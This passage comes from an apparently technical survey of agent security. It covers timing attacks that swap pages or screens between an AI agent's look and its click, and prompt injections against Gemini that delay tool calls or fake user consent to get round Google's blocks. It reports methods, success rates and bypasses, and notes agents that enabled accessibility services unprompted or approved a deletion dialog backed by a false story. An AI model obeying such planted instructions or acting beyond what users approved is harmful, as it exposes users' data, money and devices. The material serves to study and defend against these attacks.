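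Other clients seem to offer less protection. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients did not ask for approval again when a description changed. Some may have improved since then. A thread on the Cursor forum reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ignores notices of changed tools during a session, and mentions a similar report about Claude Code. This might accidentally keep an altered description from the model for a few hours, but restarting the session can load the new list.

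When the provider controls the server, the operator can judge the tool only by its effects. Test calls can help, but a dishonest provider may make the server behave well in tests and differently for real users. It is better to compare the agent's requests with a record that the provider cannot edit. In the postmark-mcp case, the email service's logs would have shown an extra recipient on every message, and a simple program could have compared the logged recipients with the ones the agent had specified.

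## Web pages that change between the agent's look and its click

An agent on the Forbes website chooses a link to click, but an advertisement loads on top of the link before the click lands, so the agent clicks the advertisement instead. This example comes from DynWeb, a 2026 benchmark that tests browser agents for TOCTOU flaws. The page changes within a single step, while the model is still working out where to click, whereas the file in the shared-folder example changed between two tool calls.

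A model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds to reason through one step in a browser, and the page can change before the agent clicks. A slow connection can cause such a change by accident. An attacker can also publish a page that looks normal at first and changes after a set delay.

### Which changes matter

Most changes to a page are harmless. If a banner at the bottom changes while the agent is choosing a link at the top, the click still opens the right article. A TOCTOU flaw needs two things: the page changes, and the same action now refers to a different element or value. In symbols, the flaw occurs when

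*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and B(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ B(*a*, *s*₂)

Here *s*₁ is the page's state when the agent looks, and *s*₂ is its state when the agent's action *a* takes effect. B(*a*, *s*) is what *a* refers to in state *s*, including any value the agent relied on in choosing *a*. On the Forbes page, *a* is a click at one point on the screen, and B changes from the link to the advertisement.

DynWeb covers three kinds of change.

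**Layout changes** move, cover or replace parts of the page. In one case, the agent has to enter a news site and summarise an article. After the agent looks at the page, a subscription pop-up appears over the "Enter" button, and the click lands on the pop-up's button. In another, an advertisement loads late, pushes a product down the page and takes its place.

**Data changes** alter a value the agent relied on but leave the page layout the same. For example, a user wants a plane ticket for no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the click. The click still lands on the "buy" button, but the purchase now exceeds the user's limit. The next page does not show the new price, so the agent cannot catch the change there either.

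**Expiring state** makes a step invalid because too much time has passed. The deadline is real, unlike an invented countdown on a shop page. For example, an agent reads a one-time login code, but the code expires before the agent submits it. The site rejects the code and issues another. If the agent always takes longer to submit a code than the code lasts, this can repeat indefinitely.

### Ten agents on 14 cases

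The researchers built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five tasks on real websites. Two of these used the rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon home pages. The other three used a share price on Yahoo Finance, the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people were editing. The ten agents were all open source and included Browser-Use and sample agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

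| Kind of change | Built cases | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

The agents were remarkably consistent. Seven failed all 14 cases, while the other three avoided every layout failure but failed everything else.

These results show that all ten agents have the flaw, but not how often it would cause trouble in ordinary use, because the test pages were designed to change while the agent was planning. An agent that doesn't look at the page again before it acts can't notice a new price, so it is almost certain to fail when the data changes.

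On the real sites, such changes also happened without an attacker, though some of the resulting failures were minor. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had since been updated. The price changes every few seconds during market hours, so a person reporting it could fail the same test. DynWeb records only whether the mismatch occurred, so opening the wrong promotion on eBay counts as much as buying a ticket that is too expensive.

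### Clicking a point or choosing an element

Layout changes affect the agents differently because the agents specify their targets in different ways. Some look at the page and return screen coordinates. If another element moves to those coordinates before the click, the agent clicks that element instead.

Other agents refer to an element of the page. A browser keeps a live, structured description of each page, called the Document Object Model (DOM), with an entry for every link, button and piece of text. An agent can tell the browser to click a particular entry wherever it is on the screen. If an advertisement pushes a button down, the click still lands on it. If the button disappears, the action usually fails with an error, which is much safer than clicking whatever has replaced it.

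Whether an agent withstands layout changes seems to depend on how it acts rather than how it sees the page. Midscene, which reads the page's structure but clicks by position, failed every layout case. WebVoyager passed them all; it uses screenshots but acts on page elements. This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the agents differ in other ways and the researchers did not change the clicking method within a single agent, but the explanation fits how each method works.

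Choosing an element does not help when the element stays the same but its meaning changes. The agent buying the plane ticket presses the button it intended to, and the agent logging in types the code into the correct box. A hostile page could also keep a button in place but change where it leads.

### Watching the page while the model plans

The researchers' defence, pre-execution validation, watches the page during the gap and checks for changes just before the agent acts. When the agent captures the page, the software attaches two built-in browser monitoring tools. One records elements that appear or disappear, and changes to text or selected properties, such as a link's destination or whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Both ignore purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.

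The model then plans its action as usual while the monitors log any changes. When the action is ready, the software carries it out only if the log is empty. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this defence to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. They counted a case as a failure if the flaw appeared in even one run. The agent had failed all 14 cases without the defence but failed none with it. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

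A system prompt that warned the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The agent still did not look again before it clicked, so it acted on the old page. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a general reminder against temporal blindness.

The defence can only detect changes that reach the page. A login code might expire on the server while the page looks the same, and an airline might raise a fare before the page updates. In both cases the log would be empty and the software would let the agent continue.

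### The gap that remains

A browser gives outside software no general way to freeze a page, so the final check and the click are two separate commands, and the page can change between them. The researchers measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds, which is about 77 times shorter than a planning time of 10 seconds.

It is also harder to hit. A page that changes too early triggers the alarm, and one that changes too late has no effect. The attacker must therefore predict when the model will finish planning. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. If *w* is shorter than that range, the attacker's best chance with a single scheduled change is

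*w* / (*b* − *a*)

For a planning time of 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In the researchers' tests, the attack succeeded less often, in 2 of 1,000 trials with a change at a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 with a change at a random time.

A 0.3% success rate is low for one attempt, but an agent that retries automatically gives the attacker more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Alerting the user after each cancelled action makes that many attempts unlikely. An operator who replaces the alert with automatic retries should limit the number of retries.

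### When a busy page blocks every action

The defence is stricter than the definition of the flaw because it checks whether the page has changed in any of the ways it monitors, not whether the agent's action now refers to something different. An advertisement that refreshes in a corner can therefore cancel a click on an unrelated button.

The researchers acknowledge that advertisements and other moving elements can cause unnecessary pauses, but they do not report how often this happened or how many tasks the protected agent completed. Their score counts only the flaws that occurred, so an agent that never clicked anything would also have a perfect score. On a page where the Bitcoin price updates every few seconds, the monitor would probably cancel almost every action.

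A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If harmless changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that none occurs during *g* seconds of planning is

e^(−λ*g*)

If a page changes every 10 seconds on average and the agent plans for 10 seconds, the agent can act in about 37% of attempts. If the page changes every 2 seconds on average, the agent can act in fewer than 1%. A page that shows a countdown for a login code changes its text every second, so the monitor could keep blocking the agent until the code expires.

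This gives an attacker an easy way to stall the agent. The attacker no longer has to put anything under the cursor or predict when the agent will click. A small piece of text that changes every second would cancel every action on the page. The delay may be all the attacker wants if the user is trying to buy a ticket before it sells out or cancel a subscription before it renews.

### Checking only what the action depends on

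A narrower check would ignore most of this activity. The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google Chrome, includes such a check for the browser's own agent. Just before each action, the browser compares the live page with the agent's last observation. The check is synchronous, meaning the browser does nothing else until it has the result, so its own state cannot change between the check and the start of the action.

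The check mainly examines the element the agent is about to click. Chromium has separate error codes for a target that no longer exists, a different element at the same point, and a target that another element covers. A banner that refreshes elsewhere on the page would not block the click. But the check does not compare text such as prices, so the agent could still buy the $700 ticket. The broad monitor can stop that purchase, but it also stops many harmless actions, most of which the narrow check would allow.

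The check may not protect every user. It blocks an action when a different element is at the click point only if a certain feature is on, and that feature is off by default in a copy of Chromium's code from March 2026. Google can change such settings remotely, so the feature may be on for some or all users. Even with the feature off, Chromium rejects a click at screen coordinates if the frame under that point has changed since the agent looked. A frame is a separate document embedded in a page, and many advertisements load in one, so this rule might well have stopped the click on the Forbes advertisement.

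Comparing two screenshots is another way to check the target, but some changes leave no visible trace. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested a screenshot-based defence for desktop agents against a transparent layer that appeared over a web page. The layer intercepted the agent's click without changing any pixels, and the attack succeeded in 44 of 45 trials. The defence raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but very little on the screen was moving then. A check of the page's structure is more likely to find a transparent layer, because the browser must determine which element will receive the click.

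To catch a change in the ticket price as well, the software would need a list of the values the agent relied on. The model could write this list when it chooses its action, naming the button, the flight and a maximum price of $600. Ordinary code could then check those items just before the click and ignore the rest of the page. Nobody seems to have tested this on DynWeb. The weakness of this approach is that the code will not check the price if the model leaves it off the list.

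The agent can also respond to a change by reading the page again instead of stopping. In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), it does this when the URL changes, a menu or dialog opens, or an action fails. A separate model call then returns a short list of the elements that matter for the task, with their current values. This lets the agent recover from a harmless change without asking the user. But the agent plans again after each reading, so an attacker who keeps changing something relevant can still keep it busy.

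An operator can vary how the agent responds to a changed page according to the action. If the agent opens the wrong article, it can go back. The DynWeb paper suggests that another model call could compare the result of each action with what the agent intended, although this takes extra time and the model may judge wrongly. That check comes too late for a payment, so before paying, the agent should look at the page again a limited number of times and, if it keeps changing, tell the user.

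### What browsers and websites could do

The researchers also propose two new browser functions. One would briefly freeze the part of the page around the target while the agent clicks. The other would let the agent submit an action with a condition, such as the button's expected identity and position. The browser would check the condition and act in one indivisible step, or return an error if the condition no longer held. This would close the remaining 0.13-second gap and avoid false alarms from unrelated parts of the page.

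Websites can help by keeping buttons in place and advertisements away from the main controls, which would also prevent some wrong clicks by people. The agent's software could copy login codes straight into the form without another model step, just as a fused tool shortens the gap between two calls.

Even a frozen page can show an old price. As with the bank transfer, the surest remedy is for the airline's server to check the $600 limit when it takes the order. The user's payment software can also check the limit, in case the seller is dishonest.

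## Phone and desktop screens swapped while the agent is thinking

Many agents work outside the browser, on a phone or desktop where several apps share one screen. If a call comes in just as a phone agent is about to tap "Send", the tap can answer the call instead. An app can also cause this mistake on purpose by bringing something else to the front while the model is still thinking. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) described the flaw in agents that click based on a single snapshot of the screen, and in 2026 researchers measured it on Android phones and a Linux desktop.

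### How an app redirects a tap on Android

Android keeps apps apart. A notes app cannot press a button in a banking app, and it cannot send a text message or use the camera without the user's permission. A phone agent has much wider powers, because its job is to tap and type in whatever app the user names. In *Zero-Permission Manipulation*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) show how an ordinary app can use the agent's powers through an attack they call Action Rebinding.

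In one example, the user asks the agent to write "Hello" in a notes app. The agent opens the app, captures the screen and sees a button for a new note. While the model works out its next step, the notes app opens a shopping app whose "Purchase" button is at the same point on the screen. The agent then taps that point and buys something.

Two features of Android make this possible. An app can ask the system to open another app without special permission, because apps often have legitimate reasons to do this. The system also delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen when the tap arrives, and the agent cannot specify which app the tap is for.

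The attacker needs to know where the target button appears and roughly how long the agent thinks. The attacker can measure both in advance on a similar phone. The user must also have installed the attacker's app and given the agent a task that involves that app.

### Results for six agents

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 harmful tasks. Five of the agents used Qwen3-VL-Plus, and AutoGLM used its own model. The gaps in the table are averages for three kinds of task, and the last column shows how often each agent accepted a confirmation dialog that the attacker had prepared it for.

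| Agent | Harmful tasks completed | Observation-to-action gap | Returned to the attacker's app | Accepted the dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 15 of 15 | 10.96–15.43 s | 100% | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 15 of 15 | 10.95–11.98 s | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 14 of 14 | 9.90–11.19 s | 45.7% | 4 of 10 |
| AppAgent | 10 of 15 | Not reported | Not reported | 3 of 10 |
| mobiagent | 13 of 14 | 5.50–5.58 s | 100% | 6 of 10 |
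| AutoGLM | 13 of 15 | 4.18–5.18 s | 45.7% | 10 of 10 |

Two agents could not make online purchases at all, so they have only 14 tasks.

The paper reports a 100% success rate for redirecting a single tap but doesn't give the number of trials. This rate measures only where the tap landed, and the attacker did not always get the intended result. One redirected tap was enough to start uninstalling an app, but the uninstall failed because AutoGLM did not get through the required confirmation.

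Eight of the 15 tasks needed only one redirected tap. These included sending a text message, taking a photo and installing an app. In another, the tap gave an app access to the photo album, and that access can continue after the agent's task ends.

Android deliberately makes it laborious to turn on an accessibility service, which can let an app read the screen and act in other apps. When the attacker's app only opened the settings page for the service, agents often went through the remaining menus and turned it on without being prompted, reasoning that the app needed it. Qian and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

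### Why the agent keeps coming back

A redirected tap leaves the agent in the wrong app. The agent notices when it next looks at the screen, and most agents then try to return to their task, as they would after a pop-up or a lost connection. This otherwise useful habit takes the agent back to the attacker's app, which can show another harmless button and redirect another tap. Android usually keeps the target app as the agent left it, so the attacker can work through a purchase one screen at a time. The researchers chose target apps they knew would keep their state.

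Three of the five agents in this test returned to the first app every time. The other two returned in 45.7% of cases. When they failed, it was mostly because they tried to go back through the target app's own screens instead of reopening the first app. An attack that needs four redirected taps requires three returns, which these two agents would complete about 10% of the time if the returns are independent.

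The attacker's app can improve those odds by posting a notification over the spot where the agent will tap to go back, so that the tap opens the attacker's app. Using a notification weakens the claim that the attack needs no dangerous permissions, because one of the four malware scanners the researchers tried rated the notification permission as dangerous. None of the four identified the app as malware, which is unsurprising because opening another app and posting a notification are both ordinary behaviour.

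AppAgent was the hardest agent to lead through a long attack, though largely by accident. It chooses its targets from a list of elements in the foreground app, and that list doesn't include Android's notifications. An attacker could still redirect single taps because AppAgent, like Midscene in the browser tests, reads the list of elements but then taps a point on the screen.

Telling an agent to stay within certain apps can also backfire. Qian and colleagues found that a restricted agent treated the unexpected app as an error and took the most direct route back to the attacker's app, though they give no figures for this. The restriction affected what the agent tried next but evidently did not block the tap that had already gone to the wrong app.

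Confirmation dialogs stopped the attack more often, but only when they looked out of place. In one test, a dialog asked whether to delete the selected files. Agents accepted it in 1 of 60 trials when it followed an unrelated screen, and in 34 of 60 when the attacker's app had first shown a message about a full cache. A dialog meant for a person is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent can answer it. Qian and colleagues distinguish this attack from prompt injection because the text contains no malicious command. The difference is small here, since the message was false and was meant to get the agent to approve a deletion.

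### Pauses that widen the gap

Developers sometimes make an agent wait or reason further before it acts, to reduce mistakes. Qian and colleagues list among their findings that forced delays of this kind widen the gap and make the attack more reliable, but they report no comparison with and without a delay. The reasoning behind the claim is sound if the delay comes between the look and the tap:

gap = time to reason and act + length of the pause

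A three-second pause would lengthen AutoGLM's shortest average gap from 4.18 to 7.18 seconds. During the pause, the model can only reconsider a screenshot that may no longer match the screen. The extra time would have helped these attacks little, since they already redirected every tap with gaps of about four seconds. It would help an attacker more against an agent that is fast or whose timing is hard to predict.

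Self-checks can also lengthen the gap between when an agent reads the screen and when it acts. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that calls to the model for planning, reflection and judging account for most of the delay in desktop agents. Late steps in a long task can take three times as long as early ones, so a gap measured at the start may greatly underestimate later ones.

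A pause does no such harm if the agent checks the screen again afterwards. Suppose a user takes 20 seconds to approve a payment. If the agent then taps without checking, it relies on a screenshot that is more than 20 seconds old. Taking a new screenshot after the approval, and comparing it with the one the user approved, would keep the benefit of the pause without lengthening the time between the agent's last check and its tap.

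### Three kinds of interference on a desktop

Xu, who tested the transparent web page layer described earlier, also studied two other kinds of desktop attack. The agent ran on Ubuntu Linux, worked from screenshots and clicked at screen coordinates. On ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, the gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6 and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Because the tasks were few and the gaps varied so much, the true average could easily be a second or two higher or lower, but even the shortest gap was long enough to change a screen.

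Each attack began one second after the agent took a screenshot. In the simplest attack, a new window appeared, and it redirected Claude's click only if it filled the whole screen. A small banner in the corner never intercepted the click, because Claude clicked elsewhere. A dialog in the middle of the screen didn't intercept it either, but it usually made the agent give up, so an attacker could still use one to block the agent's work.

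In another attack, the attacker opened a window in advance, kept it hidden, and then brought it to the front over the "Place Order" button on a checkout page. The third attack used the transparent layer, which sent the order form to the attacker's address.

The table shows the attack success rate for each model without a defence, based on 45 trials per figure.

| Interference | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
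|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The raised window failed against Qwen3.6-plus because Qwen clicked 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge, not because it detected or resisted the attack. The attacker had positioned the window for the point where Claude clicks. GPT-4o also aimed lower than Claude, but some of its clicks fell inside the window. Xu expects that an attacker who measured Qwen's aim and moved the window would succeed nearly every time. Nobody tested this, but the explanation fits the results for the other two attacks, which covered the whole screen or page and worked on Qwen in every trial.

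Claude's 66.7% against the full-screen window is harder to explain. Any click would have landed on that window, so the agent presumably did not click in the other 15 trials. Fifteen is also the number of trials for one of the three tasks, so the agent may have handled one task without the mouse. If so, the lower figure is not evidence that Claude was more careful.

### A check just before each click

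Xu's defence, Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), takes a new screenshot when the model has chosen its action and compares it with the old one. It has three layers, and the software cancels the click if any of them finds a suspicious change:

- **The target.** The software compares a small square around the planned click in the two screenshots, using a standard measure of how similar two images are in structure.
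- **The rest of the screen.** It counts how many pixels outside that square have changed and cancels the click if the share exceeds 0.2%.
- **The list of windows.** It looks for new windows with words such as "security" or "warning" in their titles.

The whole check takes less than 0.1 seconds and needs no model call. With Claude as the agent, it stopped the attack in all 180 trials that used new or raised windows. Half of those trials used the corner banner or the central dialog, which had not redirected any clicks even without the defence, so the other 90 trials, with the full-screen and raised windows, are stronger evidence.

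The first layer, which compares the target, caught every raised window. The second, which compares the rest of the screen, caught the banners, dialogs and full-screen windows that the first missed. Checking the list of windows caught nothing that the other layers missed. It could not detect the raised window, because that window was already on the list when the agent first looked, and an attacker can avoid the title check by choosing a different title.

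This defence almost never stopped the transparent layer, and the one time it cancelled a click, the cause was an unrelated flicker in the browser. Xu recommends adding a check of the page's structure, like the page monitoring in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the paper behind DynWeb. That monitoring does not cover other windows on the desktop, so a desktop agent would need both checks.

It is unclear how often the check would raise false alarms, because almost nothing moved on the desktop in the trials without an attacker. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. An ordinary message notification or a video playing in another window is larger than that. The check could therefore stall the agent on a busy desktop, whether by accident or because an attacker intended it, just as the page monitor could on a busy web page.

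The tests also did not include an attacker who tried to get around the check. As with the page monitor, a short gap remains between the check and the click. A program in the same desktop session might be able to detect the check and act just after it, rather than having to guess the moment.

### What each attacker could do anyway

The desktop success rates look as alarming as those on the phone, but the desktop attacker starts with far more power. Xu assumes the attacker can already run any program in the user's session, for example through malware or a compromised software package. On an ordinary desktop, such a program can often read the user's files and send them elsewhere without the agent. A browser extension that can rewrite a checkout page could redirect an order whether a person or an agent places it.

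The desktop attack mainly helps the attacker avoid suspicion. The agent made the click and reported that it had pressed "Place Order", so the user may blame the agent or the shop. The attack would be more serious if the agent could reach something that the malware could not, such as a remote computer shown in a window, but Xu did not test this.

On the phone, the system denies the attacker's app access to text messages, the camera and other apps, but the agent's taps provide that access. Action Rebinding is therefore the more important result, even though it depends on the user sending the agent into the attacker's app. The app must also avoid acting while a person is using the phone, since a person would see the shopping app appear. Qian and colleagues suggest ways for an app to distinguish an agent from a person but do not report testing them.

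### Tying a tap to an app

Qian and colleagues explain why existing defences miss the attack. Malware scanners find no malicious code, tools that look for deceptive overlays find only genuine apps in full view, and monitors of the agent's reasoning find a sensible plan. The researchers propose no defence of their own, but call for new ones that keep the agent's view and its action tied to the same context.

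The most direct way to do this would be to attach a condition to each tap, so that Android delivers it only if the intended app is still in front. That would have stopped the notes app from buying anything. Android would need to check the condition and deliver the tap in one step, like the conditional click proposed for browsers. There appears to be no published test of this on Android. The condition would protect only against a switch between apps. It would not have stopped the transparent layer on Xu's checkout page, because the layer belonged to the same browser window as the button. An instruction to press a particular page element would avoid both the layer and the raised window.

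Google has taken a different approach for assistants that come preinstalled on a phone. Its *Android Computer Control* describes an assistant that works in the background on a virtual display, with up to six apps that the user has approved. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a similar arrangement, which the user can watch and take over. Calls and pop-ups on the main screen should therefore no longer interfere with the agent's taps. But if the notes app and the shopping app are both approved, one might still be able to open the other at the wrong moment. Third-party agents like the six in the study cannot use this system, and no published study seems to have tried Action Rebinding against it.

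According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code on a Mac asks the user to approve each app for the session and hides the others while Claude works. Claude Code also lets Claude look at browsers but not click in them through screen control, which would rule out a click on a checkout page like Xu's. But Anthropic warns that clicking a link in an approved email app may open Chrome even if the user hasn't approved it. The software can't stop that window from opening, though it can keep Claude from seeing it.

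OpenAI advises users of its Codex agent to cancel the task if the agent starts interacting with the wrong window. Cancelling can limit a long attack that depends on the agent returning repeatedly, but the agent may already have made a payment with a single redirected click.

### Watching the screen or freezing it

Software can also watch the screen continuously instead of checking it once before the click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NIGHTWATCH, a small program that examines every frame and can interrupt the model's reasoning or cancel an action, so the model doesn't spend time finishing an outdated plan. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes Chronotope, which updates an unfinished decision when the screen changes and keeps the parts that are still valid, so the agent need not stop for every notification. NIGHTWATCH works from pixels, though, so it would have the same difficulty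 as PUSV with a transparent layer.

A visual check must also examine the screen on which the click will land. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a guard that compares an image of the click target, and the model's stated reason for the click, with examples of permitted and forbidden actions. The check takes about 14 milliseconds per click. They list screen changes before the click as one of three causes of wrong clicks, but not among the causes the guard covers. If the guard receives the screenshot the agent used to plan, it will check the harmless button instead of what is now on the screen. A fresh screenshot solves that problem unless the attacker controls the software that takes it, a case they also consider.

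Freezing the interface would remove the need to compare pictures. Xu rejects freezing the whole system while the model thinks, because it would break apps that need to keep running and make the computer unpleasant to use. A pause of several seconds at every step would also interrupt calls, videos and downloads. A much shorter freeze, like the one proposed for browsers, is more practical. The system could block window changes only while it checks the target and delivers the click.

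For payments and deletions, the system can instead leave the last tap to the user. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes Gemini as designed to ask for confirmation before it buys anything, and Google's system for preinstalled assistants lets them hand control to the user at such moments. If the user presses the final button on the live screen, that tap doesn't depend on the agent's old screenshot. This works only if the agent cannot press the button itself, because the agents in Qian and colleagues' tests readily accepted a dialog that fitted a false story.

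## Instructions that wait for the user's next reply: the Gemini case

An agent can refuse a malicious instruction at first and still carry it out one message later. Google's assistant Gemini had this weakness. In an attack called delayed tool invocation, the attacker puts text in an email or document that tells the assistant to use a tool only after the user's next reply. Unlike the attacks on screens, this one doesn't need to be timed to the second, because the user's reply triggers the action.

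### A block that lasted one turn

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the weakness in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, and described it in February 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. When he gave the assistant content with instructions to use its tools, it would look up flights, hotels and YouTube videos. It would not use the Workspace tool, which can read the user's emails and documents. Google had evidently blocked that tool in any turn in which Gemini read untrusted content. (A turn is one message from the user and everything the assistant does in response.)

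Rehberger then wrote an email that told Gemini to search his files when he made his next request. Gemini read the email but did not search his files right away. In the next turn, it opened the Workspace tool even though he hadn't asked it to, found a document and printed its text in the chat.

The harm was limited because the text appeared only on the user's screen. Google had already closed a route through which a chat could leak data to an outside server. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if someone found another such route, or if Gemini gained tools that could write as well as read.

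### False memories after an ordinary reply

By late 2024, Gemini could save facts about a user for later conversations. Google's block seemed to cover this memory tool too, but in February 2025 Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* showed that delaying the tool call until the user's next reply again got around the block.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked Gemini for a summary. Gemini summarised the text and then, as the instructions required, offered to tell him more. When he accepted, it saved false memories that he was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. The instructions also listed "no" as a trigger, so Gemini could have saved the same memories if he had declined.

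### Why "yes" looks like the user's own request

A model must interpret a user's "yes" from the context. In Rehberger's test, the context contained both an innocent offer and a planted condition that a "yes" would satisfy. Gemini's summary included the condition, so it now appeared in Gemini's own words instead of a stranger's document. The latest message came from the user, and Gemini treated the use of the memory tool as something the user had asked for.

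Google's block failed because it considered only the current turn. Let *u*ₖ be 1 if untrusted content enters the conversation in turn *k*, and 0 otherwise. A check applied only at reading time blocks sensitive tools in turn *n* if

*u*ₙ = 1

When the user replies "yes", Gemini reads nothing new, so *u* returns to 0 and the block ends. The planted instruction is still in the context. To cover it, the check has to consider every turn so far:

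max(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ) = 1

Rehberger recommended a rule of this kind. Once a conversation contains untrusted content, every sensitive tool call should need the user's confirmation.

### Calendar invitations that open windows

A malicious document works only if the user gives it to the assistant. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, avoided this requirement by putting the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds.

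The attack spread beyond the calendar agent, although Gemini's design should have contained it. A central model, the orchestrator, assigns work to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart home and so on. Each agent keeps its context private, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. But the calendar agent has to report event titles to the orchestrator, and the planted instruction came with them. When the user thanked Gemini for the list, the orchestrator started the smart-home agent, which opened the windows.

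The 14 scenarios fall into five classes. The table gives the risk rating for each.

| Class | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the current conversation | Phishing (very high), abusive speech (high), spam (medium) |
| Poisoning long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the calendar's own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
| Starting another Gemini agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
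| Starting another app | Streaming video of the user through Zoom (critical), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

At least two of these attacks were not new demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues relied on Rehberger's memory attack for disinformation and described the worm as a possible extension of the email theft. They ran the other attacks on their own accounts but did not report how often each one worked.

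### Scoring the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a car-security standard. They rated each scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact and kept the highest of the four ratings. They rated opening the windows as critical because someone could photograph the user at home, and rated a possible burglary one level lower.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most of the scenarios got 3 for ordinary equipment, 2 for moderate expertise, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing the user's email address, 3 for less than a day's preparation and 2 for relying on something users often do:

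(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating. The paper states that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of 14 (71%) in that range.

Google had judged Rehberger's memory attack very differently, rating both its likelihood and its impact low. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* reproduces the explanation Google gave the news site Ars Technica. Google considered the attack unlikely because an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the planted text. It considered the impact low because memory has little effect on a session. Rehberger objected that a corrupted memory could make the assistant withhold information or misinform the user. He accepted that Gemini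 shows a notice when it saves a memory, but thought many people might ignore it.

Google and Nassi and colleagues both rated the overall risk of disinformation through memory as low, but they disagree about its likelihood. Google treated the user's part as something an attacker would have to trick them into, which might fail, while Nassi and colleagues treated it as something people do several times a day. The calendar attack supports the researchers' view, because the user only asks about the week's events and never has to pick out a suspicious file. But neither side measured how often real users would receive such an invitation, ask Gemini about it and then give the right reply.

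### Google's defences and a false consent

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Before the paper came out, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical" but also thanked the researchers for helping it stop a new kind of prompt injection.

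The paper estimates how much a set of defences, similar but not identical to Google's, would reduce the risk. It assumes that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

This is just below 1.2, where "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely", so the critical threats drop to medium. One more point on any factor would have left them at high.

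Less than six months after the first report, Or Yair, one of the paper's three authors, had found a way around Google's new checks. His employer, the security company SafeBreach, published the work as *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). Gemini now refused the old technique in every attempt. The new attack planted its text in message notifications, which Gemini's voice assistant can read aloud.

Yair noticed that Gemini would still open a window if it first asked the user for permission and the user said yes. He inferred that the new check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to determine whether a short reply made sense as consent. In the variant that worked, Gemini's output included a request for permission that the user did not notice or understand, so a "yes" to something else counted as consent.

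With this variant, Yair opened windows and started a Zoom video stream. He also got Gemini to save a false memory and schedule a recurring task, which the older technique had failed to do in his earlier work with Nassi and Cohen. Voice assistants suit this kind of attack because they ask a question and then switch on the microphone for an answer.

The bypass also casts doubt on the paper's estimate of the remaining risk. Yair worked out the check by trial and error, without inside knowledge of how Google had built it. If the knowledge score rises from 0 to 2, the score it had for the original attacks, the average becomes 1.5 and the critical threats return to high.

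SafeBreach reported the variant on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. SafeBreach describes the fix as a filter on incoming text, which leaves open whether Google also changed what counts as consent. If it did not, an attacker whose planted text gets past the classifier might still obtain a false "yes".

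### Does it matter when an instruction arrives?

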